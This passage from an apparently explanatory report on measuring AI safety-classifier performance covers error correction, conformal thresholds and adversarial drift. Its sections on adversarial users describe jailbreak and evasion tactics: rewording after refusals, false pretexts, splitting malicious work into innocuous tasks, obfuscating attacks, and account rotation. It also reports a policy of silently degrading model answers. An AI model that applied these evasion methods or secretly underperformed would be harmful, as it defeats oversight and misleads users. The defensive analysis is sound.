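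The operator should also have someone else check that single violation, because a labelling mistake would add the same 1,237 to the count.

### Correcting for labelling errors

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. Suppose a labeller with recall *R* and false positive rate *F* processes a random sample with true prevalence π. The share it labels as violations is

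*q* = π*R* + (1 − π)*F*.

Solving for π gives

π = (*q* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*).

If *R* is 0.90, *F* is 1.00% and the labeller marks 1.05% of exchanges as violations, the true prevalence is 0.05 / 89, or about 0.06%. Nearly everything the labeller marked was harmless, and the estimate depends on the small difference between *q* and *F*. The table shows how the estimate changes if *F* is slightly different.

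| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.95% | 0.11% |
| 1.00% | 0.06% |
| 1.05% | 0 |
| 1.10% | −0.06% |

An error of 0.05 percentage points in the false positive rate can double the estimate or reduce it to zero. Recall has a much smaller effect: lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 only raises the estimate from 0.056% to 0.063%. The operator would need about 150,000 harmless exchanges with reliable human labels to measure a false positive rate of about 1% to within 0.05 points with 95% confidence. Those exchanges would also have to resemble current traffic, because the false positive rate depends on what people are talking about.

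Dobi and colleagues include the correction as an option, but in production they report the uncorrected figure and track the labeller's error rates separately. On test sets labelled by policy specialists, their model's F1 was within about 0.5%, in relative terms, of human reviewers' F1. This is reassuring for common violations. For very rare ones, the false positive rate on ordinary content matters more, and it is hard to infer from F1 on a test set.

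An uncorrected figure can still show trends if the labeller's error rates stay constant, though it understates them. In the example above, if violations stopped, the measured share would fall only from 1.05% to 1.00%.

### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a more general way to correct a model's labels. The operator doesn't need to know the model's error rates in advance. The model labels a large random sample of *N* exchanges, and people label a smaller random sample of *n*, which the model labels too. If *f* is the model's label and *y* the human one, the estimated prevalence is

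π̂ = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ᵢ + (1/*n*) Σ (*y*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ).

The first term is the model's estimate, and the second is the model's average error on the exchanges that people checked. The errors cancel on average, however inaccurate the model is, if the human labels are correct and both samples are random.

For example, a model labels a million exchanges and marks 1.05% as violations. People check 20,000 of the million and find 11 violations, 10 among the 210 exchanges the model had marked and one it had missed. The average correction is (11 − 210) / 20,000, or −0.995 percentage points, so the estimated violation rate is 0.055%.

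In this case, though, adding the million model labels makes the estimate less precise. Its 95% margin is about ±0.14 percentage points, while the human labels alone, with 11 violations in 20,000 exchanges, give the same 0.055% with a margin of only ±0.03 points. The model's false positives add more noise than its correct labels remove. When violations are rare, the basic method is more precise than human labels alone only if more than half of the exchanges the model marks are violations.

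A refinement multiplies the model's labels by a factor chosen from the data so that a poor model has little influence. When *N* is very large and violations are rare, this reduces the variance by a fraction roughly equal to the model's recall times its precision. If recall and precision are both 90%, the variance falls by 81%, and the operator needs only about a fifth as many human labels. In the example, where precision is under 5%, the variance falls by about 4%.

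Unequal sampling helps here too. People could check 2,000 of the 10,500 exchanges that the model marked and 18,000 of those it cleared, weighting each by the inverse of its probability of selection. The expected margin of error would be about ±0.015 points, half that of a uniform random sample of 20,000, for the same amount of human work. The model would then be useful mainly for deciding which exchanges people should read.

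### Traffic that nobody screened

All of these methods assume that the log is complete. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a large gap in the company's monitoring. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors produced around 133 million exchanges there. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flags, so nothing reached reviewers.

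Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent through the platforms in that period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 from the red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

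This is decent evidence against widespread, open misuse, since a contractor who asked plainly for help with a weapon would probably have been among the 1,197. It is weaker evidence about anyone who disguised a request. The search was itself a classifier, so reading only what it marked has the same selective labels problem. If the search covered only what people wrote, it could also have missed cases where the harm was visible only in the model's answer.

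A sample of 30 is too small to check the 378 red-teaming transcripts adequately. Constantin reports that, by Anthropic's account, a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Even if the 30 were chosen at random and none were concerning, there could still be about 35 concerning transcripts among the 378.

An audit sample of the unmarked exchanges would not settle the question either, because even one successful request for help with a weapon could matter. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than ten of the 133 million exchanges were violations, reviewers would have to label about 34 million and find none. For harms this rare and severe, the operator has to rely on evidence that its search would detect a violation, such as results from tests with planted examples.

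Clubic reports that Anthropic sees the incident as a sign that similar undiscovered gaps are more likely to exist. The blogger thezvi (2026) shares this worry in *Anthropic Risk Report* and thinks that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have found a way to bypass them rather than a jailbreak. Traffic that bypasses a classifier never appears in its records, so the operator should draw audit samples from an independent record of everything the model answered, such as the one it uses for billing or capacity planning. The operator should also regularly compare the number of exchanges in that record with the number the classifier scored.

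## What can statistics guarantee if future traffic resembles past traffic?

An audit sample measures how well a classifier did on past traffic. To guarantee anything about the next exchange, an operator has to assume that it resembles the old ones. The standard assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the past and future examples would not change their joint probability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) give two common cases in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*: independent draws from one distribution and random draws without replacement from a finite collection.

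If an operator shuffles a month of labelled violations and sets a threshold using half of them, the shuffling makes the two halves exchangeable. But the operator can't shuffle in next month's violations, so it has to assume that they are exchangeable with this month's.

### No misses among *n* violations

Suppose an operator draws *n* violations at random and the classifier flags all of them. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *m* gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

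*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a classifier catches every violation in a random sample of *n* labelled violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3/*n*, because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. With 300 violations and no misses, the bound is about 1%. To certify a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, the operator needs about 30,000 labelled violations and no misses. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the operator would then need about 47,000.

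The company in the earlier example has 1,000 violations a day among 10 million exchanges, so to collect 30,000 it would have to find every violation for a month. Because of the selective labels problem, it would also have to find them without relying on the classifier's flags.

### Setting a threshold by rank

An operator can use the 3/*n* bound to test a threshold they have already chosen, or use *split conformal prediction* to choose a threshold that meets a target. The "split" is between the data used to train the classifier and the data used to set the threshold.

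Suppose the operator has 999 known violations that it did not use in training, and wants to miss no more than 1% of future violations. It sets the threshold at the 10th lowest score among the 999, and the classifier flags any output that scores at or above the threshold.

This works because the next violation can be ranked with the other 999. If the 1,000 violations are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new one is equally likely to have any rank. The classifier misses it only if it scores below the 10th lowest of the old scores. At most nine old scores are then lower, so the new violation is among the ten lowest of the 1,000, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%. Ties can only make a miss less likely, because the classifier flags a violation that ties with the threshold.

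For *n* known violations and a target miss rate α, the operator sets the threshold at the *k*th lowest score, where *k* is α(*n* + 1) rounded down. In the example, the classifier misses nine of the 999 known violations, or 0.90%. The gap between 0.90% and 1% makes up for fitting the threshold to those particular violations.

The same argument limits false alarms, using harmless exchanges and the highest scores. To guarantee a false positive rate of at most 0.05%, the operator needs at least 1,999 harmless examples and flags only exchanges that score above all of them. The next harmless exchange has at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of doing so. With fewer examples, even a threshold at the highest score can't guarantee this rate. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the usual convention for this case, which is to make the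 threshold infinite, so the operator flags nothing.

Harmless examples are much easier to get than violations. At two minutes each, people could label 1,999 random exchanges in about 67 hours, and nearly all would be harmless. Finding 999 violations in a uniform sample would take about 10 million labels, or 333,000 hours. An operator could instead use violations written by red-teamers or a language model, but the guarantee would apply only to violations like those. If the operator samples suspicious exchanges more heavily, it needs a weighted version of the method.

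The guarantee holds for any classifier, even one that assigns scores at random. Such a classifier would meet the 1% target for misses by flagging about 99% of all traffic. One threshold can keep both misses and false alarms within their limits only if the classifier separates the two kinds of exchange well, and calibration can't provide that separation.

### Average guarantees

The 1% miss rate is an average over all violations. Suppose 90% of violations are in English and 10% in Indonesian. A classifier that misses 0.5% of the English ones and 5.5% of the Indonesian ones has an overall miss rate of 1%, so it meets the target even though its miss rate is eleven times as high in Indonesian. The same can happen with a topic or a group of users.

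No method can guarantee exact coverage for each individual input from a finite sample without assumptions about the distribution (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025, *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*). But an operator can get a guarantee for a large group by calibrating on that group alone. A 1% limit requires at least 99 violations per group, so 50 topics in each of 20 languages, or 1,000 groups, would require at least 99,000 violations.

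It may still be worth setting separate thresholds for the most dangerous categories. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) studies AI agents that fill in forms such as payment orders. The average risk across all fields can look acceptable even if the agent too often lets untrusted text determine the recipient or account number, so the paper sets a separate threshold for each type of field.

The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. An operator has only one set, and its violations may be unusually easy to detect. If violations are independent and their scores don't tie, the true miss rate with the threshold at the 10th lowest of 999 scores follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution. Its mean is 1%, but about 46% of calibration sets give a true miss rate above 1%, and about 5% give one above 1.6%. The independence assumption matters because, as *Learn then Bet* (2026) points out, exchangeability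 alone doesn't generally guarantee good coverage for a particular calibration set.

A threshold based on the highest of 1,999 harmless scores is less reliable because it depends on one example. About one calibration set in 20 would give an actual false positive rate above 0.15%, three times the target. For the company in the example, that would mean more than 15,000 false alarms a day instead of 5,000. The excess would not average out over time, because the company applies the same threshold to every exchange. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about its own conformal method, whose basic guarantee covers a single new prompt and not a whole stream.

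### Stronger and broader guarantees

*Neyman–Pearson classification* addresses the risk that the calibration set is unrepresentative by chance. The operator chooses a limit α on one type of error and a small probability δ of exceeding it. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) tests the common practice of choosing a threshold that keeps the error rate on the available data below α. With α set to 5%, only about half of the classifiers built from 1,000 simulated data sets had a true error rate below 5%.

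Their method uses a stricter rank. If the threshold is at the *k*th lowest of *n* violation scores, the true miss rate exceeds α only when fewer than *k* of the *n* violations fall in the lowest-scoring α share of all violations. The probability of that is at most

Σ C(*n*, *j*) α^*j* (1 − α)^(*n*−*j*), summed over *j* = 0, …, *k* − 1,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n*. The operator picks the largest *k* that keeps this sum at or below δ. With 999 violations, α = 1% and δ = 5%, that is the 5th lowest score instead of the 10th. The chance of exceeding the limit falls from 46% to 2.9%, but the lower threshold causes more false alarms. Even using the lowest score, the operator needs (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which is the calculation behind the 3/*n* bound.

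Tong and colleagues also applied the method to forecasts of state-led mass killings, which followed only 60 of 6,365 observations. They suggest that a forecaster who can tolerate false alarms in 40% of the observations not followed by a killing might promise, with 90% confidence, to miss at most 20% of the killings. An operator with a few dozen examples of a very rare type of violation is in a similar position.

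*Conformal risk control* replaces the yes-or-no question of whether the classifier missed a violation with a loss of any size up to a fixed maximum. The loss could reflect severity, or the share of a harmful answer that a user receives before a streaming classifier stops it. Lowering the threshold must never increase the loss. If the maximum loss is 1, the operator picks the highest threshold for which

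(total loss on the *n* calibration examples + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 treats the next example as the worst possible case. Suppose a missed weapons answer counts as a loss of 1 and a missed phishing email as a loss of 0.1. With 999 violations and α = 1%, the total loss can be at most 9, which allows, for example, four missed weapons answers and 50 missed phishing emails. Like split conformal prediction, this method controls only the average over calibration sets. *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses conformal methods to bound the safety risk of a language model's outputs, also assuming exchangeability.

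Some systems require the operator to choose several settings together, such as the two thresholds of a cascade, and changing one may raise or lower the overall error. *Learn then Test*, a 2021 paper, introduced a method for these cases. The operator lists candidate combinations of settings in advance and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that its error rate is above the limit. After correcting for the number of tests, the operator keeps the combinations for which that hypothesis is rejected. With high probability, every combination kept is within the limit, so the operator can choose the one with the fewest false alarms.

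The correction requires more data or weakens the guarantee. With 100 candidates and 95% confidence overall, the simplest correction requires each candidate to pass at a level of 0.05%. To show a miss rate of at most 1%, a candidate with no misses must be tested on 757 violations, compared with 299 for a single setting. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters false claims from model-written image descriptions, reports that covering all its candidate thresholds at once weakened its limit from 10% to 17%.

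| Method | What it limits | Type of guarantee | Fewest violations needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Miss rate | Average over calibration sets | 99 |
| Conformal risk control | Average loss, up to 1 per violation | Average over calibration sets | 99 |
| Neyman–Pearson classification | Miss rate | 95% confidence | 299 |
| Learn then Test, 100 candidates | Miss rate or another average loss | 95% confidence | 757 |

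These minimum numbers are enough only if the calibration set contains no misses. The figure for Learn then Test also depends on the statistical test. Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that *IntroConformal* uses, would require about 15,000 violations for even a single setting at a limit of 1%, because it doesn't account for how rare misses are.

### Does it matter that text is high-dimensional?

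The rank argument uses only the order of the scores, and each exchange has a single score. So 999 examples are enough, even though an exchange can contain thousands of words and a language model represents each word with thousands of numbers. The calculation is the same for a keyword counter as for the probe with 188,000 weights in Anthropic's example.

The operator must finalize the classifier before calibrating it. In an exercise by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, the standard guarantee no longer holds when someone picks whichever of two models has the lower error on the calibration data. The operator can make such choices on separate data, or treat the models as candidates in Learn then Test.

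Dimension does matter when developers train the classifier, because a model with more inputs and weights generally needs more data, or a good starting model, to learn to distinguish harmful traffic from harmless traffic. A badly trained classifier can still meet its limit on misses, but only with a threshold so low that it flags a lot of harmless traffic.

*Uniform-convergence bounds* try to guarantee performance from the training data alone. They hold for every classifier in a family at once, including whichever one training selects, so they don't need a separate calibration set. They do depend on how flexible the family is. A standard measure of this is the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. According to one textbook bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the family that makes no errors on *n* independent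 examples has a true error rate of at most

(2/*n*) × (*d* log₂(2e*n*/*d*) + log₂(2/δ)).

For a linear probe, *d* is one more than the number of weights, or about 188,000 here. Guaranteeing a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence would require more than 500 million violations. With a fixed classifier and a separate calibration set, 299 are enough. For a network with billions of weights and a realistic amount of data, the bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Researchers have found tighter bounds for some networks, but calibration is usually far simpler. Tong and colleagues avoided bounds of this type because they require more data than many applications have.

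Dimension also matters when an operator compares old and new traffic. Weighted conformal methods, which are meant to correct for a shift, require an estimate of how much more or less common each kind of exchange has become. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) estimated this change from the internal representations of four safety classifiers. For three of them, the representations had so many dimensions that a simple model could separate old from new text perfectly. Every old example then received the minimum weight, which made the correction useless. Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions raised coverage by 20.5 percentage points for one classifier and 33 for another, in tests on text from a later period.

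High-dimensional inputs give an adversary more room to search. A 20-word request with five acceptable choices for each word can be phrased in about 95 trillion ways. The 1% limit applies to violations that arise as they did in the past, not to the best phrasing someone can find. Even if each new phrasing had only an independent 1% chance of getting through, a user who tried 100 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

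### Tests on moderation and email

Researchers have only recently begun to apply these methods to guard models. Villate-Castillo and colleagues (2025), cited by Leong, used conformal prediction in content moderation to estimate how much annotators disagree. The most detailed test, *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), used three language models to detect unwanted emails, about 71% of them spam and the rest phishing. It used 2,000 legitimate emails to set conformal thresholds with a target false positive rate of 1%, and compared these with ordinary thresholds chosen on a validation set.

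| Model | Distinct scores | Ordinary threshold: recall | Ordinary threshold: false positives | Conformal threshold: recall | Conformal threshold: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 1,176 | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 11 | 93.8% | 4.0% | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 10 | 88.7% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 0.1% |

All three conformal thresholds met the target. The ordinary method did worse on Claude than it needed to. At a true false-positive rate of 4%, its threshold should have flagged about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, but the target allowed only 17. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. The method probably handled tied scores poorly, and counting every validation email at or above the threshold might have avoided most of the problem without conformal theory.

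GPT-4o lost much of its recall under the conformal threshold because it returned only ten different scores, so the threshold that met the target was far stricter than necessary. When Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o's answers vary randomly and averaged three runs, they got 105 distinct scores and a recall of 73.2%, with false positives at 0.5%. Coarse scores are a bigger problem when the target is tighter. At a false-positive limit of 0.1%, BERT's recall was still 96.8%, but Claude's fell to 4.0%.

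Reasoning guard models, like those in *Reasoning's Razor*, can have the same weakness. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines one that gave 99.8% of its inputs a score of almost exactly 0 or 1 and kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false positive rate of 1%. A conformal threshold would be valid for such a model but would not recover the lost recall.

Bista and colleagues also tested calibrating on emails from a different source. When they calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from Enron and tested it on legitimate emails from the SpamAssassin collection, the false positive rate was 2.1%, about twice the target, even though nobody in either collection was trying to defeat the classifier. When they used SpamAssassin emails for both, the rate was 1.1%.

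## How do adversarial users change the traffic over time?

In the email test, a change of source doubled the false positive rate, even though nobody was trying to defeat the classifier. Some users of deployed language models do try to defeat classifiers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, propaganda, fake dating apps and weapons research.

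### Learning from refusals

A user whose request is refused learns that something in it triggered the refusal, and can reword it and try again. One operator in Anthropic's report ran an election manipulation service in Malaysia and negotiated milder wording when Claude refused. Another, in the Central African Republic, had Claude score radio staff on criteria that included political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political element, he gave it a neutral name and kept the scoring. Google's threat intelligence team described a similar case in November 2025. After Gemini refused a request, the attacker claimed to be taking part in a security competition, got an answer, and used the same excuse for other requests.

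Some attackers search systematically. To get training data for its own model, an AI laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the hidden reasoning that Claude produces before it answers. Nearly all failed, but the laboratory built a larger campaign on the few that worked. If 12 of the 12,000 had succeeded, recall would have been 99.9% on the trial but could have been close to zero on the campaign, which would have used only those 12 techniques.

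Most users don't need to search for methods that work, because others share them. Shen and colleagues, in *"Do Anything Now"* (first released in 2023), collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. They found 28 accounts that had kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The five most effective prompts had a success rate of about 95% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. That success rate is out of date, but it is probably still true that a few persistent people refine a method and many others copy it. Copied prompts are easier to catch, because they arrive in nearly the same form from many accounts.

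Organisations also share methods privately. Anthropic describes a Chinese state security bureau that wrote an internal manual on using AI, with a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst. Members of an Iranian opposition network shared an AI agent whose memory files included ways to avoid detection.

### Replacement accounts

People can regain access after their accounts are banned. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude, but the operator regained access within days. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news.

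Replacement accounts have no record of earlier flags. In other cases, violations are mixed with unrelated traffic. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers, only one of whom used it to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox. A French-speaking activist used stolen access keys, so his requests were mixed with those of the keys' legitimate owners. An operator that scores accounts by their pattern of use would have trouble detecting the violations in either case.

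Users can also take their refused requests elsewhere. The virology platform's developer modified it to send prompts to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable 5 and turned to an older Claude model and another company's model because its staff judged that those models had weaker safeguards. The operator that loses such users will see fewer violations, although the same people may be doing the same work on another service.

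### Disguise

A user can also make a violation look like legitimate work. An Iranian operator who was building surveillance software broke his projects into web development tasks that looked harmless individually. Claude refused nine in ten of his openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when he spread the work over smaller sessions. (A later section deals with detection across many exchanges.)

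Sometimes a single exchange contains nothing to detect. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps. In two weeks, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The system prompt read like one for an ordinary role-play service. The fraud was telling customers that they were talking to real people, and neither that claim nor the payments appeared in the conversations.

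In scientific work, users may barely disguise what they are doing. Two researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to study or redesign toxins, largely with therapeutic aims. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this work through by design, because it targets known weapons. One researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions of certain toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports. Anthropic does not claim that either researcher intended harm, and concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such technical work.

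### Falling recall without any learning

Recall can fall even if no user changes their behavior, because enforcement removes the accounts whose violations are easiest to catch. Suppose 800 accounts break the rules openly and 200 do so in disguise, each producing one violating exchange a week. The classifier flags 95% of the open violations and 20% of the disguised ones, so its recall is 80%. Half of all flags lead to a ban. Banned users don't return, no new users join, and the remaining users don't learn to evade the classifier better.

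| Weeks of enforcement | Open offenders left | Disguised offenders left | Recall | Violations missed that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 80% | 200 |
| 1 | 420 | 180 | 73% | 165 |
| 2 | 221 | 162 | 63% | 141 |
| 3 | 116 | 146 | 53% | 122 |
| 4 | 61 | 131 | 44% | 108 |

The classifier is no worse at detecting either kind of violation, but the disguised kind now makes up most of what is left.

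The size of the effect depends on how much recall varies between accounts. Let *r* be the classifier's recall on one account's violations, *R* the average of *r* over all violating accounts, and *b* the chance that a flag leads to a ban. An account survives the week with probability 1 − *br*, so the average recall among the survivors is

(*R* − *b* × mean of *r*²) / (1 − *bR*).

Subtracting *R* gives the change in recall over one week:

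−*b* × Var(*r*) / (1 − *bR*).

In the example, the variance is 0.09, so the first week of bans lowers recall by 0.5 × 0.09 / 0.6, or 7.5 percentage points. If the classifier were equally good at catching everyone, the variance would be zero and bans would not change recall.

In practice, new offenders keep arriving. If they arrive in the same 80:20 mix and leave only when banned, an open offender lasts about two weeks and a disguised one about ten. Recall then settles at

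1 / (0.8/0.95 + 0.2/0.20) ≈ 54%.

A test set that reflected the mix of newcomers would still give 80%.

Recall can fall in this way even when enforcement is working. Over the four weeks in the table, recall nearly halves, but so does the number of missed violations. If the original 1,000 offenders had instead learned to evade the classifier well enough to cut recall to 44%, it would miss 560 violations a week. An operator should therefore track the estimated number of missed violations as well as recall.

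None of the reports discussed here directly measures this effect for a deployed language model, but they contain signs of it. Anthropic remarks that open malicious intent often indicates an unsophisticated actor, since more capable ones can hide it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The highest-risk actors often looked ordinary in the number and type of techniques they used. One espionage group got the maximum risk score with 30 techniques, though dozens of medium-risk actors used a similar number. The group stood out because it had an AI agent carry out many stages of an attack in sequence.

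### How far to trust threat reports

Threat reports are good evidence that a tactic exists, but they can't reliably show how common it is because they cover only the cases that companies detected. Anthropic also says it selected the most notable and novel cases for its reports.

Many of the people caught were careless. The staff of three Iranian propaganda bodies used VPNs to hide their location, then repeatedly named their employers to Claude. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed their concerns about operational security. More careful users are less likely to appear in threat reports.

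Tips from outsiders give some idea of what companies miss. Anthropic found the operation in the Central African Republic after people investigating the Wagner Group contacted it, and one in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip about people who had returned to OpenAI's platform. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), a lead from WhatsApp started the company's investigation of a scam network in Cambodia. In these cases, the companies' own monitoring did not flag the activity first, but three cases are too few to estimate a miss rate.

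Successive reports from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest some trends. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI agents to carry out much of a hacking campaign. By September 2026, it had found the same approach among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone activists. Its first report on influence operations covered one commercial network, while the latest covers nine operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in October, noted that more of the groups the company disrupted seemed to use several AI models. The next edition, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), adds that these groups may use different models at different stages of their work.

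Some of these changes may reflect better detection or a wider choice of cases. Guru and colleagues have the most systematic figures. The share of banned accounts that they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% between March and September 2025 to 56% over the following six months. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also included only accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to classify their techniques. The risk score is partly based on Anthropic's classifiers, so changes to the classifiers could affect both which accounts enter the data and how they score. At least some of the increase is probably real, since more attackers were asking for help inside networks they had already entered, but it is unclear how much.

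### What a disguise costs the attacker

Some disguises make the model's answers worse, because it has to decode the request and disguise its reply while it works on the problem. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of the graduate-level science test mentioned earlier. The model answered 74.2% of the questions correctly when asked plainly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and obscured the output.

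Each question has four possible answers, so guessing alone would score 25%. If *a* is the measured accuracy, the share of questions the model can answer without guessing is roughly

(*a* − 0.25) / 0.75.

| | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 74.2% | 66% |
| First attack | 32.3% | 10% |
| Second attack | 49% | 32% |

By this measure, one attack destroyed about 85% of the model's ability on the test and the other about half.

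The loss matters most to someone who needs expert help over many steps and can't tell which answers are wrong. An expert can discard the bad answers and ask again. Someone who wants a phishing email may hardly notice the loss, because writing one takes far less ability than doing graduate-level science. A false excuse, such as the security competition, causes little or no loss, because the model still works in plain language.

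Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also worry about the difference between the two scores, and expect attackers to find disguises that preserve more of the model's ability. As models improve, even a heavily disguised request may get a better answer than a plain one did from an older model. The test covers only two attacks on one model, so it can't establish how much a disguise typically reduces a model's ability.

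Users who move to a weaker model face a similar drawback. One researcher was planning experiments on avian influenza, and Anthropic's classifiers restricted him to the company's weakest models. Anthropic judges that most of the help he got was clerical. This protection lasts only as long as the researcher can't get a stronger model elsewhere. The virology platform's developer had already found a competitor's model that would answer some of the prompts Claude refused.

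### Ordinary change

Violating traffic also changes for reasons unrelated to classifiers. The Bangladeshi operator wrote in Bengali because his audience reads it, not to avoid an English-language classifier. According to OpenAI, criminal groups rarely keep to one kind of scam and switch opportunistically, so a group that ran investment frauds last month may run romance frauds this month even if the classifier caught none of the investment frauds.

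The shift towards agents, which carry out tasks through software instead of only answering questions, is probably mostly of this kind too. In the study by Guru and colleagues, 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Agents are useful to attackers for the same reasons they are useful to other programmers. But they produce long records of commands and file contents, which look very different from the chats a company may have trained its classifier on.

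New models change what people ask for and what counts as a violation, so a question that was acceptable on an old model can be restricted on a new one. Anthropic considered its 2025 models too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, so it gave them less stringent safeguards. It can't rule out such help from newer models, and Fable 5 restricts a wide range of biology questions that have both harmless and harmful uses.

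Operators can use harmless traffic as a partial control. If requests in Bengali or sessions with agents also increase among ordinary users, the operator has little reason to suspect evasion. Evasion is more likely if accounts reword requests soon after a refusal, or if one form of violation becomes common just after the operator blocks another. Timing is less informative when a company releases a new model and new classifiers together, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, because either could explain a change in traffic.

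The two kinds of change also interact. An operator might expand into a new language for commercial reasons and unintentionally leave a gap in the classifier's coverage. Once users discover that requests in that language get through, some who don't speak it may start using it.

### Visible and hidden safeguards

Since users learn from refusals, an operator might try to hide its interventions. Anthropic did this for one type of request when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. If a request involved building frontier language models, Fable 5 would answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user. The company disclosed this policy in the model's system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic did tell users when a classifier flagged a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's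 answers), which a weaker model, Opus 4.8, then answered.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) gives arguments for and against these safeguards. The main security argument for them is that many automated attacks depend on feedback about whether each attempt succeeded, and a slightly worse answer is a much less clear signal than a refusal. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers with a method that relies on whether the classifier flags a prompt.

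Readers of the essay disagreed about how easily attackers could recognise the weakened answers. One argued that a determined state or company would study the pattern and learn to spot them. Another doubted this, since outsiders had never seen what the unrestricted model could do in AI research. Poor work is probably easier to detect for someone who can run the code the model writes and measure its speed than for someone who asks for advice on research strategy.

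Honest users face the same uncertainty. If the classifier flags harmless work by mistake, the user gets a worse answer and doesn't know to complain. According to the essay, complaints about visible refusals have helped Anthropic make its classifiers more precise, and a hidden safeguard could expand without outsiders noticing. The damage also extends beyond the 0.03%. Some safety researchers hesitated to use Fable 5 at all because they couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard.

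Anthropic reversed the policy within days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its explanation. The company said that visible safeguards have to be robust because users can probe them, which takes time, while it could target hidden ones more narrowly and release them quickly with very few false positives. It called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as in the other categories. A reader of the essay noted that the visible version had a much higher false positive rate, which Anthropic hoped to reduce.

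Hidden degradation may slow down an automated search, but it also deprives the operator of complaints that would reveal mistakes, and it gives honest users answers they can't trust. These drawbacks weaken the case for it. Another question in the essay is why, if the method is so much more robust, Anthropic didn't use it for cyberattacks, where the danger seems greater.

An operator can keep a flag secret without making the answer worse by monitoring offline. Any ban then comes later, when it is harder to link to a particular request. Attackers therefore learn less, and the operator doesn't mislead anyone about the quality of the answer, but the flag comes too late to withhold an answer that violates policy.

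## Which guarantees survive when the traffic changes?

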